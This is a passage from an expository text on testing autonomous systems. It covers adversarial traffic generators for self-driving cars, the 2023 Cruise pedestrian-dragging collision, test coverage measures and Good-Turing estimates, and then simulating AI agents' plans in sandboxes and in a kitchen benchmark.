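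The rates for AdvScene are far lower because every vehicle drives normally. Across 12 combinations of driving programs, the tested car collided in 4.20% of scenes and was at fault in 0.97%, compared with 1.34% and 0.15% for recorded starts. SceneControl, another generator, caused more than twice as many collisions as AdvScene, but the tested car was at fault in only 0.87% of scenes.

Wu and colleagues count the tested car as at fault if it was moving and hit something with its front. This rule is easy to compute, but under it the tested car is at fault if it runs into a vehicle that has just cut in and braked, and not at fault if it drifts sideways into a neighbouring car.

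Wu and colleagues also found that training AdvScene against one driving program mainly reveals that program's failures, which do not carry over to other programs. A fair comparison of two cars therefore requires scenes generated against each, just as the insurance comparison required each plan's worst future.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

If a truck drops onto the road two metres ahead of a fast car, every plan fails, so the crash doesn't help in choosing between them. Counting such crashes would also inflate the failure rate and might lead developers to look for a fault that isn't there.

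One exception is a test that measures how hard the car hits. Suppose an obstacle appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres per second. If the car immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it still hits the obstacle, but at 6 metres per second and with less than a fifth of its initial kinetic energy. A plan that brakes is clearly better than one that doesn't, but a pass-or-fail score counts both as crashes.

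Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on the driver one has in mind. Ruan and colleagues assume a driver who reacts instantly and brakes as hard as the car allows. Take two cars in the same lane, the rear one at 20 metres per second and the front one at 10, both able to brake at 8 metres per second squared. If both start braking at once, the rear car can stop without a collision as long as the gap is at least

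$$d = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} - \frac{10^2}{2 \times 8} = 18.75 \text{ metres}.$$

A rear car that takes half a second to start braking travels another 10 metres, so it needs a gap of 28.75 metres. With a gap of 20 metres, ScenePilot would classify the crash as avoidable, even though a car with that delay couldn't brake in time. Ruan and colleagues chose the strict limit because the usual safe-distance rules would exclude many near-crashes worth studying. A developer could rerun the failures with a realistic delay to see which ones a better program could have prevented.

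Filtering out unavoidable crashes can hide the danger of reckless driving. Suppose a parked car could pull out 15 metres ahead of the tested car. At 10 metres per second, the tested car needs about 6 metres to stop, so SaFeR's generator may choose this move. At 16 metres per second, the tested car needs 16 metres. If it can't swerve either, the crash is unavoidable and the generator searches for a gentler move. The test therefore omits the danger created by the faster plan's speed. Testing both plans against the same pull-out would reveal the difference.

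### The price of realism

Even when a collision is avoidable, the generated traffic can behave in ways that real drivers never would. SaFeR limits this by allowing only moves that are likely under its model. Cui and colleagues varied the number of moves the generator could choose from and compared the resulting speeds with those of recorded vehicles. A zero in the last column would mean that the two speed distributions were identical.

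| Likeliest moves allowed | Collisions with a car that can't react | Scenes a reacting car got through | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Raising the number of moves from 10 to 20 nearly quadruples the collisions and barely changes the speeds. Raising it further to 50 adds few collisions but triples the difference from recorded traffic. On these figures, 20 is a sensible choice, but finding it took an experiment. A tester who chose 10 for the sake of realism would have seen far fewer collisions.

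Cui and colleagues compared speeds and accelerations, but a car driving the wrong way down a street at a normal speed could do well on both. A series of likely moves can also form a very unlikely path. If the generator makes two choices per second for eight seconds, and each time picks a move ten times less likely than the most likely one, the whole path is $10^{16}$ times less likely than the path made of the most likely moves. Adaptive stress testing would penalise such a path because it adds up the log-probabilities. SaFeR doesn't penalise it as long as each move is among the 20 most likely.

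A change that improves the test can also worsen its realism scores. To avoid scenes with a parked car, Wu and colleagues required the tested car to have a destination more than 25 metres away. On their own scale, the difference from recorded starting speeds rose from 0.16 to 1.18, and the difference in distance to the destination rose from 0.17 to 3.24. Most other measures changed much less. The requirement also accounts for some of the extra danger. It raised at-fault collisions from 0.14% to 0.38% of scenes before any training to cause crashes, and the training then raised them to 0.97%.

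Sampling many scenes from the untrained generator and keeping the most dangerous can achieve much of what the training did. Wu and colleagues tried this with one pairing of driving programs, drawing about eight scenes for each one they kept, and matched the trained generator on at-fault collisions and near-collisions. A team with a fast simulator might prefer this method because it needs no retraining when the driving software changes.

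### Events that nobody recorded

A more basic problem is that a filter learned from recorded traffic can't distinguish impossible events from those missing from the data. Suppose drivers lose consciousness at the wheel once in a million hours, and the recordings cover 1,000 hours. The chance that the recordings include such an event is about 0.1%. Without an example, the model is unlikely to rank the resulting movements among the 20 likeliest, so the generator will almost never produce them.

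SaFeR's scenarios leave out some fairly ordinary events. Its list of moves stops at a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, but a car making an emergency stop on a dry road can brake at about 8, so the vehicle ahead never makes a hard emergency stop. The generator also controls only one vehicle at a time, which makes it poorly suited to finding crashes that need two drivers to do something unusual together.

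Zhao and colleagues make the related criticism that methods like Feng and colleagues' steered traffic struggle to produce extreme situations beyond their training data. They use crash reports from the American road safety regulator instead. A model that can read both text and images converts a report and its road diagram into simulator code for the road layout and the vehicles' movements.

Such a model tends to replace unusual details with what it expects. To counter this, Zhao and colleagues compare the model's predictions with and without the report and boost whatever the report made more likely. If $P$ is the probability of a word given the report and $P_0$ its probability without it, the new probability is proportional to

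$$P \left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a report describes a junction with two lanes from the west. Given the report, the model assigns "two" and "three" a probability of 50% each. Without the report, it would assign 20% to "two" and 80% to "three". With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "two" rises from 50% to 80%.

Zhao and colleagues classed 88.1% of the resulting scenarios as critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for the baseline. This measures how dangerous the scenarios are, not whether they match the crashes in the reports. Crash reports include events that a small sample of normal traffic would miss, but they mostly describe what goes wrong for human drivers, and a self-driving car can fail in situations that people handle without thinking.

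### Failures in ordinary traffic

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) found many such failures in Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They read Apollo's code to learn how it switches between situations, such as following a lane or stopping at a sign. They combined 30 of these switches with the movements of one other vehicle, which travelled in the same direction and started at a safe distance and speed. They then varied that vehicle's position and speed to search for failures.

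In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. They report that 14 of these causes were previously unknown. This provides stronger evidence than the aircraft study did that a search can reveal unanticipated risks, because the ACAS X team already knew about its coordination flaw.

In one failure, the car stopped at a stop sign and never moved again. Apollo makes the car stop by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the part of the program that handles stop signs can remove the wall. If the car planned a new route after its front had crossed the stop line, the program no longer treated the situation as a stop sign, so the wall stayed in place.

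In another failure, Apollo did not change lanes because the centres of the two lanes were 3.88 metres apart and its limit was 3.80. The car could not reach the lane it needed and got stuck, and Apollo did not notify the driver.

In at least 407 of the 520 hazardous behaviours that Kim and colleagues found, the car got stuck, missed its destination or failed to carry out an emergency stop, rather than colliding with something. A generator that rewards only collisions would not search for these failures, although a car that stops permanently in a junction endangers everyone behind it. Kim and colleagues could find them because they had defined three kinds of failure before the search began.

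They also compared SafePlanner with simpler methods in nine-hour runs. SafePlanner found ten distinct bugs, while random testing found four, all in the first three hours. Removing either the systematic choice of situations or the search reduced the number of bugs SafePlanner found to seven. Both parts seem to help, though with so few bugs the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### From the simulator to the road

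The simulator results for SaFeR, ScenePilot, AdvScene and SafePlanner don't show how many of the failures would happen on a real road. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) points out that the simple rules and replayed paths in popular simulators fail to capture how real drivers respond to one another. Drivers may also treat a car differently once they notice that it drives itself, and recordings of human traffic won't include that.

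How well a failure transfers probably depends on its cause. The stop-sign failure comes from the program's own logic, so it should happen wherever the car replans its route just after crossing the line. The lane-change failure depends on distances in the map. Kim and colleagues note that converting a simulator's map for Apollo may introduce errors, so this failure could be rarer on a carefully surveyed road. In a third failure, Apollo hit a stopped vehicle that it had not reliably detected until it was about 20 metres away. The car still had room to stop, but the program prioritised a comfortable ride over hard braking. Real sensors might have detected the vehicle earlier or later.

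Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and the failures disappeared without obvious side effects in later tests. This is good evidence that they identified those causes correctly, and it makes the failures worth fixing even if nobody knows how often they would occur.

Training one driving program on ScenePilot's crashes also cut its collision rate on unseen routes from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training on scenarios from the best earlier generator cut it to 13.4%, although the program trained that way did better when an obstacle appeared in the road. The test scenes came from the same kinds of generator as the training scenes, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary traffic.

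Testers could measure transfer between simulation and the road in both directions. They could stage a sample of the simulated failures on a closed track with a real car and count how many recur. They could also check whether the generator produces anything similar to the crashes self-driving cars have had on the road. The track test would reveal false alarms, but only the comparison with real crashes could reveal a kind of failure missing from the simulator.

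Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies on public roads before widespread use, along with rules that regulators update as they learn more. A pilot could also test the simulator. If the simulator predicts one crash per 100,000 miles, a pilot of a million miles should have about ten. If there were 25, the simulator would almost certainly be wrong, because the chance of that many would be less than one in 10,000 if its prediction were right. A match would be reassuring about crashes in general, but much less so about deaths, which are too rare to count in a pilot of that size and may have different causes.

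## Measuring what tests cover: the Cruise collision of 2023

A pilot test on public roads can reveal failures that a simulator misses, but people may get hurt. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

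The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise had tested its cars in simulation, on closed courses and over millions of miles of road. Testers often look for gaps in such a programme by measuring test coverage, the share of a list of conditions that the tests have exercised, so the result depends on which conditions are listed.

### What happened at Fifth and Market

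The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the collision from the car's recordings, in a review that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk where a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The table gives the time of each step, in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her, and the condition a coverage list would need at that step to reproduce the event.

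| Time | Event | Condition for the list |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Another vehicle hits a pedestrian nearby |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | A person lies low in the lane, close ahead |
| 0 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | The car hits a person its lidar can barely detect |
| 1.78 | The car stops | The person is under the stopped car |
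| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | The car does not register that it is already in an acceptable place to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | The test is still running |

The Cruise software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. It determined this from the last position its sensors had recorded for the person or object. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software registered a side impact and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

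Exponent concludes that the first impact may have been unavoidable and that a typical human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pointing out that, by Exponent's own calculation, the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before contact. That was when she landed in its lane, so the car would have had to react instantly or anticipate the danger. It had enough information to anticipate it. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other.

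The dragging is much less disputed. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### A shorter test would have been enough

A coverage list could include every condition in the table and still miss this accident. Testers could run one test with a person lying in the road, another with a faulty map, and a third with a pullover after a side impact, without ever combining the three. The order matters too, because a pullover does no harm if it finishes before anyone gets under the car.

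But a test could have revealed the flaw without reproducing the whole chain of events. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the software could make this mistake after hitting someone low on the ground in front of the car. How the person got there makes no difference. The map error probably wasn't essential either, since a car in an inner lane would have had a reason to pull over even with a perfect map. A simpler test would place a person on the ground in an inner lane, let the car hit them and stop, and check that it stays still for the next ten seconds.

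Koopman recounts that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The full sequence was unusual, but it is not unusual for a person to be lying in the road, because people faint, fall off bicycles and get drunk.

Even the simpler test needs a simulator that continues after the impact, represents a body under the car, and reproduces the limits on what lidar can detect at close range. The outcome measure has to count movement after the collision. A test that ended at first contact would have recorded an impact at 18.6 mph but not the dragging.

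After a collision, a self-driving car also has to choose between two plans, pulling over or staying put. Pulling over clears the road, which mattered to Cruise because the city had complained about its cars blocking traffic and emergency crews. Staying put is far better if someone is under the car. If none of the tested futures includes a trapped person, pulling over will always look better, just as the riskier database plan did when the tester left out the corrupt backup.

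*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests a third plan, in which a car that has hit a pedestrian waits for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. The Cruise car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any operator had connected. Waiting would have protected the pedestrian even though nobody had foreseen how she would end up under the car. However, the plan would also have blocked a lane for a while after minor collisions.

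### What outsiders know about Cruise's testing

*How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* (Wessling, 2022) reports that Cruise ran simulations, closed-course tests and road tests before and after it removed the safety driver. Cruise (2022) told its regulator that its cars had driven nearly five million miles, more than 600,000 of them without a driver. Cruise's *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023) describes turning road recordings into "millions of permutations" of scenarios for simulation. These variations are unlikely to include a person under the car unless something similar has happened on the road or someone adds it deliberately.

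The tests did find problems, so the risk to children was anticipated. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* describes documents that The Intercept obtained. In one test drive, a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it with a mirror at 28 mph. Cruise acknowledged past trouble tracking children in simulations but said it had resolved this. Gizmodo's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023) reports that, according to the documents, inadequate software and testing were to blame.

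It is not publicly known whether Cruise had simulated a person lying in front of its car or trapped beneath it before the collision. Exponent left Cruise's overall safety systems out of its review, and Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the published version is heavily redacted. After the collision, Cruise ran extensive simulations of "comparable circumstances", so by then its simulator could represent something close to the accident. If it could already do so before October, the testers could have found the flaw but didn't choose the right future to test. If Cruise had to extend the simulator first, running more simulations before the collision would not have revealed the flaw.

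Road testing could easily have missed the problem. After three weeks of analysis, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of seeing none in five million miles is then

$$e^{-5/10} \approx 61\% \quad \text{to} \quad e^{-5/100} \approx 95\%,$$

even if the cars had used the same software throughout. The recall covered 950 driverless systems. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. A failure too rare to appear in testing could therefore become a regular event once the fleet was large.

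### What a coverage figure counts

The simplest coverage measure for ordinary software is the share of its lines that the tests have run. For driving, testers more often list the conditions on the road. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) vary five: the car's speed (7 settings), the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist (5), their angle of approach (8), their distance (9) and when they appear (6). The researchers calculate the share of settings tested for each condition, then average the five shares.

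After more than 1,000 runs, they report 100% coverage and describe this as comprehensive exploration of the space they defined. The settings, however, form

$$7 \times 5 \times 8 \times 9 \times 6 = 15{,}120$$

combinations, and 1,000 different runs could include at most 6.6% of them. Nine well-chosen runs would be enough for a score of 100%, because no condition has more than nine settings. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the combinations they considered critical. That is more informative, though it depends on which combinations they recognised as critical.

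Neither figure would reveal the problem with Cruise's software, even if the tests covered all 15,120 combinations. The five conditions don't include whether the pedestrian is standing or lying down, or what the car does after an impact.

### Known and unknown dangers

The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, was published in 2022 and covers dangers that arise even when nothing in a vehicle is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming fault. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the Cruise collision. Koopman concludes that developers have to look for what he calls functional insufficiencies as well as defects.

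ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The table gives an example of each.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for an adult in a crosswalk | The car has trouble tracking a child, and its developer knows it |
| Unknown | The car copes with a situation nobody has considered | The car pulls over with a person underneath, and nobody has considered it |

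Developers are supposed to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, they can test the car in that scenario, change the design or restrict where the car drives. They have to search for unknown hazards, for example by driving in varied conditions or generating random scenarios, and can then fix the ones they find. Cruise seems to have learned of the dragging hazard only through the accident. It then updated the software and reported that the updated car would have remained stationary.

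Motional, another self-driving car company, tests "pre-conceived" scenarios in simulation and on a closed course, according to its *VSSA Report* (2021). For "unconceived" ones, it relies on extensive public-road driving with a safety driver. Public-road driving has the problem Kalra and Paddock described, because a hazard that appears once in tens of millions of miles will probably not appear during the test.

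The division is useful, but a developer can't use it to measure how large the unknown hazardous area is. Whether a scenario counts as unknown also depends on whose knowledge is included. A firefighter who has freed people from under cars would not have found the Cruise scenario absurd. Asking such people would cost a developer much less than waiting for one of its cars to encounter the scenario.

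### Revising the list after each round

In coverage-driven verification, engineers repeatedly test against the list and revise it. The method was developed for computer chips, which are too complex to test in every state and very expensive to correct after manufacture. Engineers first define the conditions they want to exercise and the checks each run must pass. A program then generates many random tests within set limits and records which conditions occurred. The engineers fill any gaps by adjusting the generator or writing tests by hand, and they add to the list when a failure reveals a condition they left out.

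Test records should show what happened rather than what the test was supposed to do. If a test is meant to make another vehicle cut in five metres ahead, but the car being tested slows early and the gap is 20 metres, the generator has produced a cut-in. The item should stay open, though, because the test hasn't shown how the car handles a close one.

The engineers can also build the list from the software's decisions. Cruise's software sorted impacts into front, rear, left and right. Pairing the true side with the side the software registers gives 16 combinations, 12 of them mistakes. A tester could force each mistake in simulation without knowing what might cause it. If the software registered a frontal impact as a side impact, the car would pull over after hitting a pedestrian head-on. That result should have prompted someone to ask where the pedestrian was.

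This seems a promising way to find risks that nobody anticipated. The tester only has to imagine that the software might register the collision on the wrong side, without foreseeing the Nissan or the raised leg. But the tester still has to know that the side matters, and the simulation has to represent a person under the car.

Coverage can fall when testing improves. If a team has tested all 50 conditions on its list and then adds ten more after an accident, its coverage drops from 100% to 83%, even though its tests are the same and its list is better. A manager who demands that coverage always rise gives the team a reason not to add conditions. A record of how many conditions the team has added, and what prompted each one, would probably be a better measure of the quality of the testing than the percentage.

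### Testing pairs instead of every combination

Even a modest list soon has too many combinations to test. Ten factors with four values each form $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. Combination testing instead requires every pair of values, from any two factors, to occur together in at least one test. There are 45 pairs of factors and 16 pairs of values for each, so the number to cover is

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 4^2 = 45 \times 16 = 720.$$

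Each test covers 45 of these, one for every pair of factors, so at least 16 tests are needed. In practice, a few dozen are enough. The spread set of refinery scenarios used the same idea to cover all pairs of three factors with four futures instead of eight.

This works if most failures depend on only one or two factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by examining failure reports from several kinds of software. The table shows the share of failures that involved no more than a given number of factors.

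| Software | One factor | Two | Three | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Testing all pairs would have exercised the conditions behind 97% of the medical device failures but only 70% of the web server failures. None of the failures needed more than six factors. But the data come from failures that people noticed and explained, and a failure that depends on eight factors would be harder to notice and explain. The table may therefore make failures look simpler than they are.

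As the combinations get larger, the number of tests needed to cover them rises quickly. Ten factors with four possible values each produce 7,680 combinations of three values, and covering them all takes at least 64 tests. Covering all combinations of six values takes at least 4,096 tests, which is still less than half a percent of the roughly one million possible tests.

Random tests are a reasonable alternative if tests are quick and easy to run. A random test has a one-in-16 chance of including any given pair of values, so 24 random tests cover about 79% of the pairs on average and 72 cover about 99%. Careful design reduces the number of tests needed, which matters more on a closed course, where each test may take a crew an hour, than in a simulator that can run thousands overnight.

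Driving also fits this method less neatly than software settings do. A browser option is on or off, but a person can lie in the road in countless positions. A pair that includes the value "lying down" counts as covered after a single test, even if that test misses a failure. If the car fails in a tenth of the positions, one test at a random position has a 90% chance of missing the failure, and ten such tests have a 35% chance of all missing it.

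By Exponent's account, the Cruise failure required few factors. Someone had to be low on the ground in front of the car, and the car had to have a reason to pull over, such as being in an inner lane. Testing every pair of factors might have exposed the failure if the factors had included the pedestrian's posture and the car's lane. Choosing the right factors was probably harder than covering their combinations.

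### Whether coverage predicts the faults that tests find

High coverage is useful only if it means the tests are good at finding faults. To see whether this holds for ordinary software, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, planted small artificial faults in the programs, and counted how many each set detected. Sets with higher coverage found more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults found was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as whether the tests tried both outcomes of each decision in the code, were no better at predicting how many faults a set found.

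A test cannot find a fault in code it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is much weaker evidence, because a line can run many times without the input that makes it fail. For example, a line that divides by the distance to the next car works until that distance is zero. Ordinary pullovers could have fully covered Cruise's pullover code without exposing the problem in the 2023 collision, where the car pulled over as designed but pulling over was the wrong manoeuvre.

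Later studies complicate the finding. Chen and colleagues (2020), a group that included Holmes, argued against holding the number of tests fixed in this way when comparing methods, because it produces test sets unlike those that developers use. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) studied fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. They found a strong correlation between the coverage a fuzzer reached and the number of bugs it found, but the fuzzer with the best coverage was often not the one that found the most bugs. A team can therefore use coverage to track one tool's progress but should be careful about using it to choose between tools.

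### Counting active neurons

Line coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of its code. What the network does depends on millions of numbers that it learned in training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, as part of a testing tool called DeepXplore. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, it is

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons in } N \text{ that exceed a set level for some input in } T}{\text{all neurons in } N}.$$

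DeepXplore reported that a few inputs could run all of a network's code while activating less than 34% of its neurons, so neuron coverage at least left room for tests to improve. Its method altered images to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. This exposed thousands of errors, including cases where driving networks steered the wrong way when an image was darker. The search for disagreement could account for much of this success, so the result doesn't show that activating more neurons is useful in itself.

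Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested that by adding a reward for neuron coverage to existing methods of generating difficult inputs. Higher coverage led to test sets that found fewer defects, contained less natural images and produced wrong answers in fewer categories. A tester who aimed for 100% neuron coverage could therefore end up with worse tests than one who ignored it.

One likely reason is that a single neuron rarely corresponds to a condition that matters on the road. A strange pattern of pixels may be enough to activate a neuron that no earlier test activated. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) propose measuring how the outputs of a whole layer of neurons are distributed instead of treating each neuron as on or off. They found that their measure tracked the diversity of test sets better than earlier measures did. This is an improvement, but a diverse test set can still leave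 out dangerous inputs. Developers of AI agents face a similar choice between measuring activity inside a model and listing the situations that its users care about.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

All these measures need a list, whether of lines, neurons or road conditions. The Good-Turing rule estimates how much is missing from the results themselves. Suppose a tester runs 2,000 random simulations and sorts the failures into types, and 14 of the types appear exactly once. If $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of runs, the estimated chance that the next run reveals a new type is

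$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{14}{2{,}000} = 0.7\%.$$

This works because each run can be compared with the other 1,999. A run shows a type not seen in the others only if that type appeared once, which is true of 14 of the 2,000 runs. The next run should therefore have about a 14 in 2,000 chance of showing a new type.

The estimate is uncertain. If another six types appeared exactly twice, the usual formula gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 1.2%. At 0.7% per run, another 2,000 runs would reveal up to about 14 new types, probably fewer because each discovery leaves less to find. The rule doesn't measure how harmful these would be. The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a type. Treating every collision as the same type would leave fewer types seen once and make the testing look more complete.

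I. J. Good, who published the rule, credited it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. Ecologists have since used it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. *STADS* (2018), by Marcel Böhme, applies it to fuzzing. Each distinct behaviour of a program, such as a path through its code, counts as a species. The tester can then estimate the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input exposes a new kind of error.

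Good-Turing gives an estimate even if the fuzzer has found no errors. Suppose ten million inputs produce no error, and 20 paths through the code appear exactly once. The chance that the next input follows a new path is about two in a million. If an error always counts as a new species, the chance of an error can't be higher than that, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the estimate as an upper bound. For random inputs, the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of runs gives a tighter limit of 0.3 in a million. But that limit applies only to errors that the tester's checks can recognise, while Good-Turing also covers new behaviour that nobody has thought to check for.

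A larger problem is the assumption that future runs will come from the same source as past ones. Many fuzzers violate this assumption because they learn from each discovery and direct later inputs towards promising parts of the program. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators then substantially understate the risk, because the chance of finding a given error grows as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who trusted the estimate could stop testing far too early. The researchers developed new estimators to correct for this bias.

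Self-driving cars break the assumption in other ways. An estimate from tests in adversarial traffic applies to further tests of that kind, not to ordinary driving. Cruise had released 14 major software updates in the 15 months after its first driverless ride, and each could add new kinds of failure. It had also expanded its night-time service to nearly all of San Francisco, which exposed its cars to new streets and traffic.

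A developer can check for such a change by comparing the forecast with later results. At 0.7%, the first 1,000 runs after a release should produce about seven new types of failure, or 12 at the top of the range. If 20 appear, the old estimate almost certainly no longer applies, and the developer should start a new count before expanding the service.

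## Choosing futures for AI agents' plans

A simulator for driving software has to represent roads, vehicles and pedestrians, while one for an AI agent may have to represent anything the agent can reach, such as files, websites, other agents or a kitchen. The scenario space is therefore harder to define, and testers can more easily leave out a condition that matters.

### Where an agent can try its plan

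Developers rarely want an agent to find out what a plan does by carrying it out. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of this field, points out that real actions are slow and expensive, some can't be undone, and their results arrive too late to help with the decision. The agent can instead try the plan in a stand-in for the real world.

An agent that has to move a database could first run its plan in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real system. The commands actually run, so the sandbox reproduces details that nobody thought to model, but only for the parts that somebody copied. If the company copies the database but not its backups, the test won't reveal a corrupt backup.

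A hand-built simulator follows rules that people wrote. It is fast, and anyone can inspect the rules, but it omits anything the rules don't cover.

Developers can also have a language model predict what each step would return. ToolEmu, a 2023 project, tested agents this way, using one model to simulate the tools that another model called. This works for almost any tool without new programming. However, a model predicting whether last night's backup can be restored has no information about that backup, and may predict success because restores usually succeed. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a confidently wrong stand-in can be worse than none.

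*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, combines a sandbox with a predictive model. The researchers took about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI staff had used a coding agent, and reran the last part of such sessions with a newer agent. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. It could run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session, look up past responses to similar commands, and use read-only access to network services. A second instance of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. When the simulator lacked these aids, the second instance mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

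A tester may have to work out what the outside conditions were before testing two plans under the same ones. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile phone network from an operator's written instructions. After seeing the result, the operator asks what a different instruction would have done. Their method infers which network conditions would explain the recorded result, then runs the new instruction under those conditions in a simplified simulator, reusing the language model's random draws from the original run.

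The rough simulator, given the right conditions, predicted data speed with an average error of 0.15. The error was 0.28 when Farzaneh and colleagues ran the new instruction on the full network, itself a more detailed simulation, under fresh, and therefore wrong, conditions. An agent planning ahead can't infer future conditions, so it has to draw many possible sets of them.

### Plans that work and still poison someone

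*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a simulated kitchen to look for failures that an agent would not notice while carrying out its plan. The researchers collected recipes from two how-to websites. GPT-5.4 extracted the actions and objects and drafted most of the rules, which the researchers then corrected. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, and each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that follow it.

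Suppose an agent slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then slices salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step works, but the simulator marks the board and then the vegetables as contaminated, and it reports a failure when the plan ends with the salad on the table. Lu and colleagues call this a latent failure because nothing signals it at the time. It is also irreversible, since washing the board afterwards doesn't clean the vegetables. Forgetting to turn off the oven is a latent failure that the agent could still fix.

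Six language models each planned 100 dishes, with an average of about 27 actions per dish. The table shows the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each kind. The last two columns show results for a second version of the prompt, with an instruction to predict the consequences of each step before adding it to the plan.

| Model | Stops execution | Latent | Irreversible | Latent, with prediction | Irreversible, with prediction |
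|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 20 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 45 | 43 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 34 | 37 | 37 |

With the ordinary prompt, the best model produced a plan with no failures for only 17 of the 100 dishes. Lu and colleagues ran the tests in March 2026, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

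Many failures that stop execution are mundane, such as trying to pick up an egg while holding a bowl. An agent would notice these and could try again. A tester who counted only failures that stop execution would prefer GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.6, although GPT-5.4's plans had latent failures almost twice as often.

Letting the agent try again can increase latent failures. When GPT-5.4 received feedback from the simulator after every action, failures that stop execution fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback covered only impossible actions, and each repair added actions that could spread contamination. The same could happen in a sandbox, where a plan revised until every command succeeds could still contain latent failures.

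### What the model had to be told

Predicting consequences cut the number of latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other models improved less. For two of them, the share of plans with an irreversible failure rose slightly, though a change of one to three plans in 100 could be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues tested the two parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Instructions to keep track of the kitchen's state, such as what the agent was holding and which containers were open, led to 61% fewer failures that stop execution but left latent failures unchanged at 1.13 per plan. Instructions to check for hazards halved latent failures to 0.55 per plan.

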